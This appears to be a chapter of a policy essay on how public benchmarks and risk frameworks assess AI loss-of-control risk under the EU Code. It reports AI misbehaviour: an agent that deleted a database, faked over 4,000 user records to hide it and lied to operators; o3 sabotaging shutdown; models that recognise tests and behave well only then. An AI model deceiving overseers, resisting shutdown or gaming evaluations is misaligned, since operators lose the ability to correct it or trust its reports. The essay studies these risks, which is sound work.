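The EU Code lists capabilities and tendencies that companies should consider when they assess a model. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how many of these the best-known public benchmarks cover. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which leading developers had reported using. They used a language model to label each question with any of the listed capabilities or tendencies that the question tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts.

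The table shows some of the counts. One question can appear in several rows, and some totals differ slightly between the paper's tables.

| What the questions test | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
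| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 15 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the rows under the Code's four required risks. By their count, 88.2 percent of the questions related to manipulation, 1.7 percent to weapons, 0.8 percent to hacking and 0.4 percent to loss of control.

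The grouped figures greatly overstate the coverage of manipulation because they include every question about bias or false statements. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent, tested manipulation directly. The figure for loss of control, 844 questions, is also too high. It includes 813 questions on misalignment, which mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, and a model could pass such an exam and still disobey its operators. Without those, 31 questions remain, the same number as for hacking.

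These benchmarks covered misuse about as poorly as loss of control. They covered bias far better, although a single specialized benchmark supplied 96 percent of the questions on it. If a preference for present hazards had shaped the tests, they should have included many more questions on cyberattacks.

Some of the zeros also come from the choice of benchmarks, which were mostly exam-style tests. An exam question can't show whether a model will copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues left out the confidential tests that companies run with outside evaluators, and a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly reported using. They defended leaving out the confidential tests by saying that a regulator needs evidence the public can see. That is a good reason to want better public benchmarks, but it doesn't show that nobody was testing for these dangers.

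### Newer tests and their weaknesses

Public tests for loss of control are now easier to find. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from May, covers 40 benchmarks, six of which mainly concern autonomy and control. They test for things like self-replication, covert sabotage, scheming and resistance to shutdown. (The self-replication test already existed when *Bench-2-CoP* came out.)

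Four months later, in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and ran 1,188 items from them on 18 models. They reworded each item in several ways and also placed it in a simulated job, with documents, earlier messages and some pressure to finish the task. Each model got an average score out of 100 and a worst-case score based only on its lowest result on each item.

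The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages. A worst case can't be higher than an average, but drops this large suggest that a model can pass one version of a question and fail another. On loss of control, average scores by company ranged from 25.2 for Mistral to 75.4 for Anthropic, with higher scores meaning safer behavior. The law doesn't set a score that counts as safe enough, and Emmerson and colleagues don't present the scores as a measure of legal compliance. Of the 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

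*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), published in November, does include a judgment about safety. It combines a model's motives, its ability to do harm and its skill at evading monitoring into one score. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, which the researchers considered too low to enable a loss of control. An official would need to know why they set the threshold for danger where they did. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both of which their developers had already replaced with more capable models.

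Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) audited the research behind such tests in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged whether each study measured the property it named, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. No study got the top rating on the last point.

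Overall, the raters concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a term that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The two studies they reviewed on self-replication conflicted. The verdicts also depend on how strict the raters are. More generous raters could have judged strategic deception "highly plausible", while stricter ones would have called the evidence on most properties speculative.

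One finding by Uuk and colleagues is probably out of date. They found that the evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, the ability to understand their own circumstances, including whether they are being tested. But they reviewed only models available up to mid-2025, and by May 2026 the Singapore Consensus was warning that some models recognize tests.

Poor record-keeping also makes evaluation results hard to interpret. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes three ways an agent's attempt at a task can end: it finishes, it stops safely, or it escapes its limits. A third of the evaluations in this review recorded safe stops together with outcomes that broke the rules, so readers can't tell which agents stopped safely and which escaped. In 20 of the 22 real incidents the review covers, the agent's environment failed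 to contain it. A low escape rate in a well-contained test may therefore reflect the containment more than the agent's behavior.

### Steps that lack accepted methods

Tests are only one part of risk management. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review led from Oxford, went through the five standard stages and found unresolved problems at each. Most AI standards date from before general-purpose models, and some newer safety practices for frontier AI conflict with established risk management. The research on loss of control shows how a gap at one stage causes trouble at the next:

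1. Planning. The company decides how much risk it will accept. For loss of control, there is no agreed limit to adopt.
2. Identification. It works out what could go wrong and why. Experts disagree about which abilities matter.
3. Analysis. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Uuk and colleagues chose to rate evidence instead because they thought exact probabilities would be hard to justify.
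4. Evaluation. It compares the estimate with its limit and decides whether to release the model. Without a sound estimate or an agreed limit, this is largely a matter of judgment.
5. Mitigation. It reduces the risk to an acceptable level. A company can take away an agent's internet access, but it can't show how much that reduces a risk it was unable to estimate.

Ziosi and colleagues examined the process itself rather than loss of control in particular, so many of the gaps also affect how companies handle weapons, hacking and bias. They caution that a stage may have few listed problems only because researchers don't yet understand it well.

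### Warning levels for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, tried to give officials something they could use without waiting for better science. They adapted a method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War, when analysts watched for troop movements and weapons buildups that might come before an attack. In this method, an indicator is a behavior to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it has happened.

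The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralization and drift in behavior over time. Goal misgeneralization means competently pursuing a goal that looked right during training but was not the intended one. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the far right of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going right.

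The number and seriousness of the indications determine a warning level:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Repeated incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, or measurable harm |
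| 5 | Control has broken down and harm is spreading at scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma said that the move from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the problem.

The deleted database shows how hard the levels are to apply. After the deletion, the agent created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide it and wrongly told its operators that they could not restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The description of level 4 includes three indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm, all of which are present here. But they also call the event isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like level 2, and by Verma's explanation a reversible failure should stay below level 4. In Apollo's scheme, the event is too small to count as a loss of control.

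The framework also requires no response, so an official who declared level 3 would not have to do anything. The institute took no position on the current level and promised advice on reducing the risk only in later publications. Still, the indicators give officials a list of evidence to collect, and an escape that hurts nobody can raise the level, whereas California's law is mostly triggered by casualties or very large losses.

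### What a clean result can show

Palisade Research, which runs experiments on dangerous behavior in AI, tested whether models would let a computer shut them down during a task. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common but did not stop it in every model.

Suppose a company retrains such a model, repeats the test 1,000 times and sees no sabotage. If the test closely resembles real use, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. That is useful, but the model could still sabotage up to about 3,000 of every million shutdowns.

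The calculation fails if the model can recognize the test. Suppose it recognizes the test 99.9 percent of the time and always behaves well then, but sabotages one shutdown in ten when it thinks the situation is real. The expected number of sabotages in 1,000 runs is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.1. About nine times in ten, the company would see none and report a rate below 0.3 percent for a model whose rate in real use was 10 percent.

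The result is even weaker evidence about the company's next model. The old model may have accepted shutdown because it couldn't find a way around the script, and a more capable successor might find one. The company can repeat the test only after it has built the new model, and by then the test itself may be dangerous, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026. Uuk and colleagues think there may be no responsible way to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties, because researchers can't release a model to see whether it escapes.

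A bad result is more informative because it shows that a model can behave this way under at least some conditions, but the reason for the behavior may still be unclear. Uuk and colleagues point out that one self-preservation study of 16 models made harmful action the only way for a model to preserve its goal. The models may therefore have been solving the problem they were given rather than protecting themselves.

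Researchers have proposed partial remedies. In May 2026 Apollo Research argued that evaluators need white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. This could reveal that a model has recognized a test. But Uuk and colleagues think that knowing how a model works may not show how it will behave in complex surroundings, just as knowing how a virus works doesn't tell scientists how it will spread through a population. Monitoring after release avoids the artificial setting of a test, but in the worst cases people might notice the failure too late to recover.

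### Neglect or missing science

A lack of scientific knowledge doesn't explain every gap between the risks that were named and the requirements that became law. California could have required companies to report a model's escape even when nobody was injured. That rule needed no new test, because an engineer who finds a model outside its sandbox already knows what to report. But no legislature could have written a reliable test for whether a superintelligent system is aligned. Tests for self-replication and resistance to shutdown exist but are immature.

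Uuk and colleagues note that South Korea's safety institute has loss of control in its mandate, while the American center concentrates on risks such as weapons and cybersecurity. Both can read the same research, which suggests that the difference comes from their priorities or instructions. The EU's Code does make loss of control a priority, placing it in what *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls "a mandatory floor" of risks that companies must assess, but they still have no accepted way to do so.

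Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems into three groups: those with no scientific consensus, those where frontier AI conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. If officials neglected loss of control because of how advocates framed it, the clearest signs should be in the third group, in methods that exist but that nobody applies.

The causes can also reinforce each other. Uuk and colleagues estimate that research on making AI more capable gets orders of magnitude more money than safety research. A test may be missing in 2026 because nobody paid for it in 2023. Britain's alignment fund is evidence against simple neglect, but it started too recently to have made up for the lack of funding in earlier years.

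Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

- The time it takes for a usable test to become a requirement. If regulators adopt tests for loss of control about as quickly as equally mature tests for hacking or weapons, missing science is the better explanation. A much longer delay would suggest neglect.
- Funders' records. Strong proposals that funders reject for lack of money would point to neglect. Money that goes unspent because few proposals are any good would point to missing science.
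- Drafting records. Officials may have removed a requirement because testers told them nobody could check it, or because they thought the danger was remote.
- The standard of proof. Uuk and colleagues warn that loss of control may look less well supported than risks with simpler causes, even when the danger is comparable. The fairest comparison is therefore with a present hazard that is also hard to measure, such as manipulation. A regulator who required companies to assess manipulation on thin evidence, but wanted firm proof before doing the same for loss of control, would be applying a double standard. The EU Code requires companies to assess both.
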